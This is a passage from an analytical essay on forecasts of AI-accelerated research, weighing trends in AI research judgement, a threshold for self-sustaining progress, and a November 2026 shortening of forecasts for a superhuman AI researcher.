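The trend itself is uncertain, even if all of these hold. The 95% interval for the 4.6 points runs from 3.1 to 8.8, which includes the 8 points already in Kokotajlo's forecast. Before GPT-5.2, a doubling took 15.7 points, so the result depends heavily on less than a year of unusually fast progress. If the slower trend in final scores were the better guide to what a laboratory gains, the forecast dates would be later.

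The assumption about choosing problems is the hardest to check. Suppose overall judgement is the product of two skills: the one *TasteVal* measures, which doubles every 4.6 points, and choosing problems, which doesn't improve at all. The trend could then continue for a while, with AI directing experiments more and more efficiently on problems that people chose. But searching faster within a poor problem soon brings diminishing returns, as it did in Evenson and Kislev's model when nobody improved the pool. The 88% would then be too high, but nobody can say by how much without measuring skill at choosing problems.

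### The threshold for self-sustaining progress

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) addresses a simpler, related question of when AI would speed up the search for better algorithms enough for that search to sustain itself. According to the account in *TasteVal*, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research effort by more than about 17% (an increase of 0.154 in its logarithm).

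In that paper's model, more capable AI helps research only by increasing the research work done per unit of compute used to run AI systems. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues use reported productivity gains to estimate the total effect at about 0.09 per point, or 9%, well short of the threshold. They leave research taste for later work.

Jaffe and Sherburn count better judgement as a separate benefit because it also gets more from the compute spent on experiments. A doubling every 4.6 points raises the natural log of effective experiment compute by ln 2 / 4.6 = 0.151 per point, almost the whole amount required. But this gain counts only in proportion to the share of research spending that goes to AI-directed experiments, so the rest of the required amount has to come from AI systems doing other research work better.

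That second contribution depends on γ, the return to having better researchers. If AI runs the entire laboratory, progress sustains itself when γ is above about 0.21, for almost any division of spending between experiments and AI researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues estimate that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, so the condition holds across most of that range.

The result weakens quickly if people remain involved. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of the range for γ, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn also have to assume that γ doesn't already include the benefits of better experiments. If it does, they have counted those benefits twice. If people stay because AI is still poor at choosing problems, a skill that *TasteVal* leaves out, that skill could determine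 whether progress sustains itself.

### The revised forecast of November 2026

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives as the largest single reason METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. The shorter forecasts were not based on a new measurement of researchers' judgement.

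Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. The forecasters kept their ranges for every parameter, including those for judgement, but discarded the simulations that did not match the new estimate. In the remaining simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher, which could replace all of a company's human researchers, was February 2027. The dates were later when the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because this implied slower growth between May and November.

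A simpler method, which extends the recent growth of AI judgement in a straight line, gives a date of July or September 2027. All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

In the median simulation that fit the observation, AI judgement had already matched a median researcher's by September 2026. This is an inference from the model, not a measurement. The observation had less than a 4% chance under the model, so the few simulations that fit it have unusual values and may fit for the wrong reason. Lifland and colleagues look for errors in the model that could explain the mismatch, but reach no firm conclusion.

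We also can't tell from the speed-up how much of it comes from judgement. Research effort is judgement multiplied by throughput, so a factor of 1.7 could come entirely from either, or from a factor of about 1.3 in each. In the throughput example with a ceiling of 20, a company could get the whole 1.7 from coders who work nearly five times as fast, without any better judgement. Anthropic's staff reported a coding speed-up of 4 in April, which would give about 1.6. Kokotajlo suspects that employees exaggerate, so his own estimate in August was 2, which would give only 1.3.

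If faster coding produced most of the speed-up, further gains will shrink as compute becomes the limit, but they may not if the speed-up came mostly from better judgement. Outsiders probably can't tell which explanation is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of this evidence also has several plausible interpretations.

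Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests that more compute for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. If we ignore labour, a company with 2.9 times as much experiment compute as past trends predict would double its research speed, even if nobody's judgement improved. AI would then explain less of the acceleration, which would last only as long as the company could keep adding chips at that rate.

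Tadepalli also points out that METR studied only AI research. An AI system that surpassed every human at designing training runs might still need data from other fields to surpass experts there. If research judgement comes from seeing how experiments turn out, as Sourbut argues, what a system learned from training neural networks might not help much in a biology laboratory, where experiments can take months.
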